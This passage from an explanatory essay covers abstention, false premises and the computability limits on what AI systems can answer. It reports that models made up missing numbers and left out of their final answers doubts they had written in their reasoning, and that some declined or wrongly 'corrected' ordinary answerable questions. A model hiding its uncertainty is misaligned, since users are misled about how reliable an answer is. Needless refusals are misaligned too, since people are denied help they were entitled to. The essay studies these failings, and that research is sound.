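None of the corrections above is a direct answer, so they leave the question unanswered by Belnap and Steel's definition, or Hamblin's. But unlike "I don't know", a correction such as "Einstein didn't fail mathematics" is a claim about the world and can be wrong. If a system "corrects" a question with no flaw, it withholds the right answer and also says something false. It therefore seems fairest to grade a correction like any other definite reply, as right if it identifies a real flaw and wrong if it doesn't.

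Under that rule, answering every question correctly would mean giving the direct answer where there is one and identifying the question's flaw where there isn't. Ill-posed questions would make this harder, though not impossible, because a system has to know a good deal about Einstein to see that the question about him is mistaken. The rule works badly for questions of value, where graders disagree about whether there is a flaw.

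People can also use "ill-posed" as an excuse not to answer a question that is merely difficult. Einstein kept asking whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. In a 1954 letter to Max Born, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli compared such questions to asking how many angels can sit on the point of a needle. Ten years later, John Bell proved that one version of Einstein's idea has testable consequences. If particles carry definite properties that fix their results in advance, and nothing can influence them faster than light, then certain measurements on pairs of particles must agree less closely than quantum mechanics predicts. Experiments since 1972 have supported quantum mechanics, so the question Pauli dismissed was at least partly answerable in a laboratory.

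A system could avoid answering nearly any question by replying "it depends what you mean." One safeguard is to give credit for such a reply only when the system names the question's false presupposition, or lists the possible readings and answers each. Another is to test the system on sound questions as well as flawed ones, because a system that objects to every question will catch all the flawed ones.

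### Early tests

How often people ask unanswerable questions depends heavily on who is asking. VizWiz is an app that lets blind people photograph something and ask a question about it aloud. Davis reports that 28% of the 31,173 VizWiz questions researchers collected were unanswerable. Many of the photographs were poor because the users couldn't check them, and some recordings were missing the first word or two. Most earlier collections paired clear pictures with questions written for them, so nearly every question had an answer.

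Davis explains why systems trained on those collections answered anyway. Such a system scores each possible output and produces the one with the highest score. If every question in training had an ordinary answer, the system never learned when to respond that it can't tell. Asked for the colour of a horse in a picture without a horse, it answers "brown". A chess program will also suggest a move on a board with three white kings, although the rules of chess don't cover that position. Davis sees no need to fix the chess program, since nobody will use it on such a board. But people do send blurred photographs to VizWiz, and a confident wrong answer gives them no warning of a problem.

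The best-known early test for written text is SQuAD 2.0, from 2018. Paid workers wrote 53,775 questions for it that a given paragraph seems to answer but doesn't. For example, one paragraph describes soldiers who left Jacksonville, fought a battle, then returned and held the city until the end of the war. The question is after which battle they left the city for good. The best system scored 85.8% on the original test, which had hardly any such questions, but 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0. People scored 89.5% on SQuAD 2.0, and within about a year another system had reached 83%. Davis warns that training on trick questions may teach a system only the telltale signs of a trick.

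*AbstentionBench* is a much broader test. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't give a definite answer to, and tested 20 models on them. The questions fall into six groups: those that nobody knows the answer to, those with false premises, those about facts that may have changed since training, those about matters of opinion, those missing background information, and those with unclear intent. Only some of these are ill-posed. The researchers made the questions with missing information by deleting everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems. They counted a response as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification, pointed out the flaw or answered only part of the question. A small language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

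The main measure was how often a model abstained when it should have. Models did so nearly every time on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on a medical set where the patient's description leaves out necessary details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. For opinion questions, the test counts a definite reply to a moral dilemma as a mistake, which a moral realist might dispute.

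Surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two models they compared before and after it. Abstention fell even in mathematics, the subject the training was meant to improve. When numbers had been deleted from a problem, the models often made them up and then solved the problem correctly using them. Letting one of the models reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but left its abstention the same or made it worse. The models often expressed doubts in their written reasoning that they left out of the final answer. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to say so.

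Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training causes this, since it rewards a correct final answer and so pushes models to give one. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without making them abstain much more on answerable questions. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these numbers don't describe current models.

### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the question

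A common way to make a system abstain is to have it withhold any answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, shows that this can fail because a single score does not separate the model's uncertainty about an answer from whether the question has one. A model may be unsure about an answerable question, or give a fluent, confident answer to an unanswerable one.

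He gave five small models answerable and unanswerable questions, and sorted the results into right answers, wrong answers and replies to unanswerable questions. For each question he recorded two signals. One was the probability the model gave to the words of its own answer. The other was a score for whether the question was answerable, which a simple classifier computed from the model's internal state, meaning the numbers inside it when it has finished reading the question.

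The first signal was fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones. But given one answerable and one unanswerable question, it identified the unanswerable one only 54% to 67% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The classifier on the internal state was right 97% to 99% of the time. Much of that success came from the choice of questions, because the unanswerable ones were often philosophical. A classifier based only on which words each question contained reached 87%.

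A harder test uses CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false presupposition, and these look much like the rest. The confidence signal was right 50% to 58% of the time, while the classifier on the internal state was right 69% to 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the words alone. Asking the model whether the question's premise was sound gave the right answer 64% to 67% of the time for four models, but did worse than guessing for the fifth. So these models carry a little information about false premises that doesn't show up in how confidently they answer.

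Wagner also tested the effect of telling a model to watch for false premises. He gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones from CREPE. Without this instruction, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When he told it to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the flawed questions but also 57% of the sound ones. For example, it wrongly objected that Neosporin isn't an antibiotic. When he gave the instruction only for questions that the internal classifier flagged as suspicious, the figures fell to 42% and 14%.

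How useful this is depends on how many questions are flawed. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) checked 100 real chatbot questions in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* and found a false presupposition in about 13%. Applying Wagner's rates to 1,000 questions with that mix gives a rough idea of the downside.

| Instruction to Llama 3.1 8B | False premises challenged (of 130) | Sound questions challenged (of 870) |
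|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 0 | 0 |
| Always look for a false premise | 96 | 496 |
| Look only if the classifier is suspicious | 55 | 122 |

Even with the classifier, about two in three challenges would be mistaken. The model can also challenge a premise that really is false but give the wrong correction. When the model always looked for a false premise, only 47% of the flawed questions got a correct correction, according to an automatic check.

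Wagner proposes that the system answer only when both signals are good. He let it answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of those it would get wrong. Within these limits, Llama answered 12 of the 16 test questions it would have got right when it used both signals, and 5 when it used confidence alone. Sixteen questions are too few to say how large the advantage is. All his models are also far smaller than the leading ones, and he doesn't claim the pattern holds for those.

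Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off across several methods and four sets of questions. Methods that caught more false presuppositions also wrongly corrected more sound questions. The weak point was the checking step, where models tended to reject any presupposition they couldn't confirm. On questions about cancer, Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 96% of false presuppositions when it could search the web, but accepted only 31% of true ones. On simple factual questions, it rejected 94% of the false ones and accepted 76% of the true ones. Turning on its reasoning made it accept fewer true presuppositions in all eight set-ups they tried. Reasoning made this model too suspicious, whereas in *AbstentionBench* it made models too willing to answer. Perhaps reasoning mostly makes a model pursue its task harder, whether the task is to solve a problem or to look for faults.

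After weighting the scores by the 13% figure, Wang and colleagues conclude that simply answering the question works best overall. That is reasonable for everyday questions, but their weighting treats unnecessary corrections and missed false premises as equally bad. Missing a false premise can be much worse when a cancer patient has a dangerous misconception. They also expect false premises to be more common in medicine.

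### Newer models

Models released since early 2026 are often much better at spotting nonsense, but they vary widely. Arena, which runs public comparisons of AI models, tested more than 80 of them on BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms in ways that make no sense, like the question about tensile strength. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, clearly rejected 91% of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 48%, and the worst models rejected 2%. More reasoning didn't reliably raise scores, and it lowered them for several families of models. Earlier Claude models scored far lower than Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that developers can train a model to reject nonsense.

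Every question in that test is nonsense, so a program that rejected everything would score 100%. The model must also decline to engage to get full marks, so a reply that points out the flaw and then helps with what the person probably meant may get only partial credit, even though it would be the better reply for many people. False premises that sound natural are probably harder to catch. In Anthropic's own test, as summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80% of false premises and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 76%.

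*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain for the right reason. The researchers wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic, with two versions of each. One version included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one, so that the only correct choice was "I abstain from answering". Eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, answered each version three times.

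When the correct answer was among the options, the models abstained anywhere from 0% to 63% of the time. Removing it raised that rate by only about 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 points for GPT-6 Astra, which changed the most. Abstention rates therefore depended mostly on the model and very little on whether a correct option existed. Part of the reason may be that the models had not learned what the researchers found, so they couldn't tell when the right option was missing. Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as a mistake whenever the correct answer is on the list, but it is the honest choice for a model that hasn't learned the answer.

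A test on satellite images shows that a model can recognise a question it can't answer without turning down many that it can. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks AI systems about changes to the land over four decades, and includes 12 well-posed questions that the images don't contain enough evidence to answer. Each model tried these questions three times, and ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 attempts. That is far better than the failures of 2025 would suggest, although 12 questions are not many. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35. But on ordinary questions about what the images show, Astra abstained 39% of the time, mostly without looking at an image, while Opus 5.5 abstained 4% of the time. Astra declined 25 of these ordinary questions on all three tries, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

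## Which clear questions can no machine always answer?

Some questions have exactly one right answer and no hidden flaw, yet no machine can answer every question of their kind. The standard example is the halting problem, which is the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input.

Many questions that don't mention programs can be restated as questions about whether a program halts. For example, a program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first even number that isn't the sum of two primes. It would halt if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false, so anyone who could tell whether it halts would know whether the conjecture is true.

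### The halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The usual proof starts from the assumption that such a program exists and shows that it would have to make a mistake.

1. Suppose a program H takes the text of any program, together with any input, and always correctly reports "stops" or "runs forever".
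2. Use H to write another program, D. It takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out what P does when its input is P's own text. (This is less odd than it sounds. A program that counts words can count the words in its own text.)
3. If H reports "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H reports "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H reports that D stops, D loops forever. If H reports that D runs forever, D stops.
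5. H is wrong either way, so there can be no such program.

Logicians call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable when no single program answers every question in the class correctly. For each individual question, some program still gives the right answer, as with the question about life on Mars. H can't correctly report what D does, for example, but another program can.

Half of the halting problem is also easy. If a program stops, anyone who runs it for long enough will find out. But waiting can't show that a program will never stop, because however long someone has waited, it might still stop in the next minute.

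In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives an example about safety. A program runs a second, harmless program and, if the second one stops, does something dangerous. A perfect test for danger would have to determine whether the second program stops, so it would solve the halting problem.

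Researchers had concluded that nobody could ensure the safety of a superintelligent machine. CSER objected that engineers care about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have likewise proved that an operating system does what its designers intended, and they can write programs in ways that make such proofs easier.

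### How Gödel's theorem is related

A version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which is about proofs, follows quickly from Turing's result. Suppose we have some axioms for arithmetic and rules of proof that a computer can check. We can translate statements about whether programs stop into statements about whole numbers, so the axioms may settle some of them. Suppose also that whatever the axioms prove about programs is true.

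If the axioms always settled whether a program stops, a computer could solve the halting problem. It would go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found a proof that the program stops or a proof that it never does. Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, so there must be a program for which the axioms prove neither. That program must run forever, because if it stopped, a record of its run would prove that it stops.

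Gödel's own proof came five years before Turing's and worked differently. He constructed a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "this statement has no proof from these axioms". His second theorem also gives a specific program of the kind just described. It goes through all the proofs from ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC contains no contradiction, the program never stops, but ZFC can't prove this. Most mathematicians are confident that it will never stop, partly because no one has found a contradiction in a century of using the axioms, which is good evidence but not a proof.

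### Must every language model be wrong about something?

Turing's result implies that a chatbot that answers every question, including whether a given program will stop, will get some answers wrong. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) calls this a trivial consequence of classical theory and notes that Turing discussed it in 1950.

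In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove a more general result. They treat a language model as a program that gives some output for every input. They assume that each input has exactly one correct output and count every other output as a hallucination. The model learns only from examples of inputs with their correct outputs, but it can have as many examples as it needs.

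The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of all the models, a list of all the inputs, and a record of what each model outputs for each input. The table shows a corner of such a record, with made-up numbers.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **7** | 4 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 2 | **4** | 9 |
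| Model 3 | 7 | 1 | **5** |
| Correct output | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The bottom row adds one to each number on the diagonal, so model 1 is wrong on input 1, model 2 on input 2, and so on. More training doesn't help, because each stage of a model's training has its own row. To make every model fail infinitely often, Xu and colleagues define the correct output for each input to differ from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 5 is then wrong on input 5 and every later input. One list can include every program that runs within a certain kind of time limit, and Xu and colleagues point out that all existing language models run within such a limit.

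The theorem shows that each model on the list is wrong under some possible assignment of correct outputs, but not that any is wrong about the actual world, because nobody chose the facts of chemistry or history to contradict a list of models. The bottom row is also computable, so a program that isn't on the list gets every input right. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, and conclude that real models can't avoid hallucinating. That conclusion is correct for models that always answer, but Turing's proof supports it better, because which programs stop doesn't depend on the model being asked.

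Xu and colleagues also consider models that can decline to answer. They say that once a model answers a question outside its training data, there is some formal world in which the answer is wrong. This is true, but it means only that past examples never logically guarantee the answer to a new question, just as a million sunrises don't logically guarantee another one tomorrow.

### How errors can be infinite in number and still rare

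Suzuki and colleagues strengthened the negative result by constructing a single assignment of acceptable outputs on which every program fails infinitely often. But they also proved that the probability of an error can be as close to zero as anyone likes. Both can be true because an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability.

Suppose that all possible questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that question 1 comes up with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, and each later question with half the probability of the one before. The chance of getting a question after number m is then 1/2^m. A system that answers only the first 20 questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many, but the chance that someone asks one of those is 1 in 1,048,576. If it answers only the first 40 correctly, it is still wrong on infinitely many, but the chance is less than one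 in a trillion.

The positive theorem covers any distribution of questions and any assignment of right answers, as long as each question has at least one. It requires enough training examples, all with acceptable answers, and the training questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions people ask later. Under these conditions, a certain training procedure almost always produces a system whose error probability is below whatever limit the trainers choose. If they know roughly how long questions tend to be, they can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

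The proof uses rote memorisation. The system stores every training question with its answer, repeats that answer if the same question comes up, and otherwise gives an empty reply. With enough examples, the chance that it gets a question it hasn't seen becomes very small.

This takes more data than anyone could collect. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 different strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid this problem without assumptions about how the right answers to different questions are related. When there are at most half as many examples as possible questions, some combination of right answers and question probabilities makes the system wrong at least half the time on average. Real systems do far better because right answers follow patterns. For example, a model that has learned to add doesn't need to have seen every sum.

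The theorem shows that diagonal arguments can't explain the mistakes of today's systems, because the same arguments apply to a system that is practically never wrong. It doesn't show that anyone could build such a system. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that developers should blame today's mistakes on the data or the algorithm. They compare the remaining errors to failures in data compression, which engineers ignore when they are rare enough, but accept that whether the errors can be ignored depends on the use. Ignoring them would be a bad idea where an attacker can choose the questions.

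### What abstention costs

A system that may abstain doesn't have to get any question wrong. Imamura finds a limit on how much such a system can cover, even when it doesn't have to answer the hardest questions.

Given a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic with addition and multiplication, some statements are provable, some are refutable (the axioms prove their negation), and the rest are neither. Every provable or refutable statement has a proof one way or the other, yet no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to all the provable ones and "no" to all the refutable ones. This is true even if the program may give any answer to the rest, or abstain. Logicians therefore call the sets of provable and refutable statements computably inseparable.

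The reason is another self-referential statement. Gödel's technique lets us write a statement S in arithmetic that amounts to "the system does not answer 'yes' to S". Because the system always finishes, we can prove from the axioms how it answers S by tracing its computation step by step. If it answers "yes", the axioms refute S, and it should have answered "no". If it answers "no" or abstains, the axioms prove S, and it should have answered "yes".

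Searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time eventually finds the right answer to every statement that has one or the other. But if a statement has neither, the search never ends, and the person waiting can't tell whether an answer is coming. If the system gives up at some point, it will abstain on infinitely many statements that do have a proof or a refutation, because any finite number of missing answers could be stored in the system.

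The limit also depends on the subject. Presburger arithmetic covers whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. It can express, for example, that every number is even or odd, because an even number is the sum of two equal numbers. Mojżesz Presburger found a procedure that correctly decides every statement of this kind, so a machine can answer all of them without abstaining. Alfred Tarski did the same for statements about the real numbers with both addition and multiplication, which cover much of school geometry. Imamura adds that the existence of such a procedure does not show whether a deployed chatbot will get the answers right.

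Looking answers up, or retrieval, helps when somebody has already found the answer and written it down, but it doesn't remove these limits. A real search tool is a program with a finite store of documents. Together with the model it forms a larger program, to which Turing's proof still applies. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a model with retrieval escapes the limits completely, but it treats retrieval as an oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions no program can. Even a true oracle for the halting problem wouldn't be enough, because Imamura's theorem also covers machines that have one and shows that there is a harder pair of inseparable sets for them.

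### A question that the users can answer and the system can't

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that a system that never makes false claims can't both be trusted and reason at human level. They call a system trusted if its users assume that it never makes false claims. They say that it reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

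The proof uses a program called the Gödel program. In the simplest version, the system always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. The Gödel program runs the system on the question "Does the Gödel program always stop?" If the system answers "yes", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. A "yes" would therefore be false, so a system that never makes false claims doesn't give that answer. The program then stops, which makes "no" false as well, so the system has to abstain. Its users, who assume that it never makes false claims, can follow the same reasoning to conclude that the program stops. They can therefore answer a question that the system can't.

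The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never finish. In that version, the Gödel program checks a written record of the system's steps instead of running the system. Similar constructions work for planning problems and for the question of whether a program ever does something harmful.

One objection is that the users have an advantage only because they assume the system never makes false claims. They can prove only that the program stops if this assumption is true, and the system could prove that too. If the assumption is false and the system says "yes", the program runs forever and the users are wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan agree that the assumption is crucial. They don't claim that people can out-reason every machine. Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas did argue this from Gödel's theorem, but critics reply that people can't be certain their own reasoning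 is sound either.

In the simplest version, though, users don't need to trust the system. They can run it on the question, see that it abstains, and know that the Gödel program will stop. A different AI system could do the same. Only the original system can't give the correct answer, because its own answer determines what the program does. A person can face the same problem. Nobody can correctly answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Will you answer this question with 'no'?", but if they stay silent, a bystander can see that they didn't answer "no". The limit therefore depends more on who is being asked than on who is cleverer. Retraining the system to handle its Gödel program doesn't remove the limit, because the retrained system has a Gödel program of its own.

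Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for a looser requirement, which they call calibration. The programs can now make random choices, so each one stops with some probability. If the system outputs "stops" on a fraction p of its attempts at a question, the program's real chance of stopping must be within 25 percentage points of p.

To defeat such a system, they build a program that repeatedly runs the system on the program's own code to estimate how often the system answers "stops". The program loops forever if the estimate is above half and stops if it is below half. If the system answers "stops" on 70% of its attempts, the program stops at most 1% of the time. If the system answers "stops" on 30% of its attempts, the program stops at least 99% of the time. (At exactly 50%, the estimation rarely finishes, so the program stops at most 10% of the time.) The system can meet the requirement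 only by never answering "stops", since the requirement doesn't apply to answers it never gives. But then the program stops at least 99% of the time.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must abstain on every attempt, but their proof rules out only the answer "stops". A system that said "runs forever" one time in ten would still be within 25 points of the truth. One contrived program also hardly affects confidence calibration in the usual sense, which is measured over many questions.

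### The consistent reasoning paradox

Someone who can answer a question can usually still answer it after a friend rephrases it. Bastounis and colleagues call this ability consistent reasoning, and they argue that a machine that has it must sometimes be wrong or say "I don't know", even about problems that another machine can solve. Their main example is a patient called Jen, who needs a total dose of 1 from two chemotherapy treatments. The treatments deliver a₁ and a₂ per second, and the question is how long to give each one so that the total time is as short as possible. In symbols,

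minimise x₁ + x₂, where a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1 and neither x₁ nor x₂ is negative.

If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, Jen should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. In general she should have only the faster treatment, and if the rates are equal, any split of the dose takes the same time.

The problem is therefore to decide which of two numbers is larger. That is easy with ordinary fractions, but Bastounis and colleagues also let a question give each rate as a program that calculates it to any number of digits. Many programs calculate the same number, so the same problem can be worded in many ways. The paradox has five parts, which apply to a suitable collection of these problems in which only one problem has more than one correct solution.

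According to Part I, if each problem has just one fixed wording, some machine always answers correctly. The machine can store the answer to the one question whose two rates are equal. For any other question, it can compare the rates digit by digit until they differ.

According to part II, a machine that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. Roughly speaking, the question that defeats it contains a copy of the machine. The program for one of the rates simulates the machine on this same question and meanwhile produces digits that match the other rate. Once the machine recommends a treatment, the program changes a later digit to make the other treatment slightly faster.

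Part III is about detecting such errors, which can be harder than solving the problem, even for someone who has been shown a correct solution. For example, when giving only the first treatment is correct, a machine that recommends only the second is also right if the rates are exactly equal, and wrong otherwise. Letting the checker make random choices doesn't help, because if it were right more than half the time on every question, a program could work through its possible random choices, take the majority verdict and be right every time.

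According to Part IV, a machine may be right without anyone being able to prove it. For example, two rates might be equal only because a certain program never stops, and this can't be proved from the axioms. A machine could store the right answer, but no machine could give a valid proof of it.

In part V, Bastounis and colleagues describe a machine that avoids all these errors by being able to output "I don't know". It takes a question and a time limit in minutes, and before the time runs out it outputs either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". If one treatment is faster, the machine will always find the answer given a long enough time limit, but if the rates are equal, it will output "I don't know" however long it has. No program can work out in advance which questions more time would help with, so the machine sometimes has to stop with no indication of whether it was close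 to an answer.

These problems are strictly easier than the halting problem, so the paradox adds to Turing's result. But its name suggests more than the theorem proves. The equivalent wordings that cause trouble are different programs that calculate the same number, not ordinary paraphrases such as "Tell me the time" and "What is the time?" People can't always tell that two such programs are equivalent either. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which argues for rewarding models that abstain, uses the theorem as motivation but doesn't apply it directly to language models, since current models may not have the consistency it assumes.

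The failing questions can also be enormous. For a machine written in MATLAB, Bastounis and colleagues can construct one that is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the machine's own program. A large language model's program includes billions of learned numbers, so for the largest systems the question could fill many hard drives. Bastounis and colleagues expect much shorter ones to exist, because only the code that handles arithmetic matters, but nobody knows how to separate that code cleanly from the rest of a neural network. The mistake could also be harmless. If the machine chooses the slower treatment because the rates differ only in the hundredth digit, Jen's treatment will take longer by a fraction of a second too small to measure.

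Bastounis and colleagues also conclude that a human-level AI can't be "almost sure" of its answers. Their proof rules out a checker that beats a coin flip on every possible question, but not one that is right 99.9% of the time on the questions hospital staff ask.

### Questions that would take too long

A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer in practice. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of n letters over a fixed two-letter alphabet. The program is easy to write, but there are 2^n strings. For n = 100, a computer that printed a billion strings per second would need about 40 trillion years.

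Presburger arithmetic has a similar problem. Any procedure that decides all its statements needs, for the hardest statements of length n, at least about

2^(2^(cn))

steps, where c is some positive constant. If c were 0.1, for example, the formula would give about 10^308 steps for n = 100. Many statements are much easier, but a system that had to answer promptly and never be wrong would have to abstain on some questions that it could settle in principle.

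Self-reference also causes trouble when there is a time limit. Any machine can find out whether a program stops within T steps by running it for T steps. But Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs the system on itself and stops only if the system says the program won't stop within T steps. If the system said so early, the program would stop in time and make the answer false. A system that never makes false claims must therefore abstain or work for nearly all T steps. Users who trust the system never to make false claims have a short argument that the program won't stop in time.

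For many practical problems, nobody knows whether a fast method exists, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is deciding whether any group of numbers from a list of 100 whole numbers adds up to exactly 5,000,000. The obvious method tries all 2^100 groups, but anyone with a calculator can easily check a proposed group. This is the subset sum problem, one of many that computer scientists call NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

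Whether a fast method can solve every subset sum problem is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. If no such method exists, as most experts believe, any system that always answers quickly will get some of these problems wrong. The hard cases may be rare, and programs for a related problem in logic routinely solve industrial examples with huge numbers of variables. A "yes" is easy to verify because the system can show a group of numbers that adds up to the target, but there may be no comparably short way to show that every group fails.

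## Can a machine answer questions about the future, the lost past and itself?

A machine with unlimited time could solve any subset sum problem, because the numbers it is given determine the answer. A question about the world can also be clear and easy to compute from the facts, but the machine often lacks those facts. Sometimes giving the answer changes them.

### Evidence that no longer exists

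For example, nobody counted the leaves on a particular oak on 1 May 1500. The leaves have rotted, and the sunlight they reflected has been travelling away from Earth for more than five centuries, so nothing can catch up with it. A machine can still give probabilities. If it knew the tree's size, it could use counts from similar oaks to give a range that probably contains the number.

Probabilities are harder to estimate when there are no comparable cases to count. Historians still disagree about whether Richard III had his two nephews killed in the Tower of London in 1483. Even a machine that had read every surviving document would need some prior view of how likely a king in his position was to do it. Two machines with different prior views could give different probabilities without either being mistaken. But new evidence sometimes turns up. In 2012, archaeologists dug up Richard's skeleton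 in Leicester and found a badly curved spine, though his defenders had long suspected that his enemies invented his crooked back.

### Chaos and chance

Missing evidence also limits predictions, since they start from measurements of the present and every measurement has some error. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A simple example is a system that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, then 0.2 (from 1.2), 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. Suppose the true starting number is 0.300001, but a machine measures it as 0.3.

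| Doublings | Predicted | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.201024 | 0.001024 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 0.432768 | 0.032768 |
| 19 | 0.4 | 0.924288 | 0.524288 |

The machine applies the exact rule without mistakes, yet its prediction is worthless by the nineteenth step. An initial error of e grows to about e × 2^n after n steps, so a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the prediction by only about ten steps. The weather behaves similarly, which is why detailed forecasts stop being useful after about two weeks.

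A machine can still give correct probabilities for a chaotic system. Weather forecasters run their model many times from slightly different starting conditions, all consistent with the measurements. If it rains in Leeds on Friday in 30 of 100 runs, they can put the chance of rain at about 30%. For dates further ahead, the runs spread out until they are no more informative than climate records. The method depends on a good model and a realistic estimate of the measurement error.

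Quantum chance is a different obstacle, because better measurement may not help. An atom of radium-226 has a 50% chance of decaying within 1,600 years, and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of decaying within the next year. On the usual view, nothing in the atom or anywhere else determines when it will decay. Some physicists think that hidden facts determine this, but the best-known theory of this kind implies that nobody can learn enough about those facts to improve on the standard probabilities. So a machine can't reliably predict when a particular atom will decay, but it can give an accurate probability that the atom will decay within a given time.

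### A question about the machine's own answer

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle at one moment. He thought it could calculate the whole future and that nothing would be uncertain to it. Chaos wouldn't limit its predictions, because its measurements would have no error. But *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proved that in a limited sense Laplace was wrong, even about a universe with no chaos and no quantum chance. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler version of the proof.

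Suppose a machine has to answer every question "yes" or "no" by 11 o'clock. Someone wires a lamp to its screen so that the lamp is on at noon if the screen showed "no", and off if it showed "yes". If they then ask the machine whether the lamp will be on at noon, either answer will be wrong.

Wolpert's proof works without the lamp. The machine is part of the universe, so its answer at 11 o'clock is a physical fact that affects the state of the world at noon. In a deterministic universe, we can ask the machine whether the world at noon will be in one of the possible states that follow from it answering "no". If it answers "no", the world will be in one of those states, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "yes", the world will instead be in a state that follows from "yes", so that answer is wrong too.

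This argument works even if the universe has only two possible histories, one in which the machine says "yes" and one in which it says "no". If the machine is asked whether the second history is the real one, its answer is wrong in both. Unlike the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, this argument doesn't need infinitely many programs. Nor is it refuted by the argument that some table of answers must be correct for any finite list of questions, which assumes that the right answers don't depend on which table the machine contains.

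More computing power doesn't help either, since the machine isn't short of time or information. Wolpert points out that even putting the future value into the program wouldn't guarantee a correct final answer. The machine could avoid a false answer by staying silent, but his definition requires a "yes" or a "no".

A second machine might answer the question that the first one can't, by watching the first machine's screen and correctly reporting whether the lamp will come on. But Laplace couldn't get every question answered by adding a third machine for the questions the second can't answer, and an overseer to choose among them. The whole collection would count as one device, with a question of its own that it can't answer.

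Two separate machines also can't both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly. Suppose someone asks one machine, Bob, whether the other, Alice, will say "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob will say "no". If Bob says "yes" and is right, then Alice says "yes", which is wrong because Bob didn't say "no". If Bob says "no" and is right, then Alice says "no", which is wrong because Bob did say "no". The proof assumes that the question given to one machine never restricts which question the other can be given.

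Wolpert also considers machines that only have to be right with some probability. He scores them on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin flip, using the best set-up for each question and averaging over the questions. Two machines can then predict each other with scores arbitrarily close to 1, as long as awkward pairs of questions like Bob's and Alice's rarely come up together. If each machine has two set-ups, chosen by separate fair coin flips, the product of the two scores can't exceed 1/4. For example, each machine could answer one of its two questions about the other machine perfectly and the second no better than a coin flip, and so be right 75% of the time.

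On this scale, probability doesn't help a machine predict its own answer. It is always right when asked whether it will say "yes" and always wrong when asked whether it will say "no", so its score is exactly 0.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

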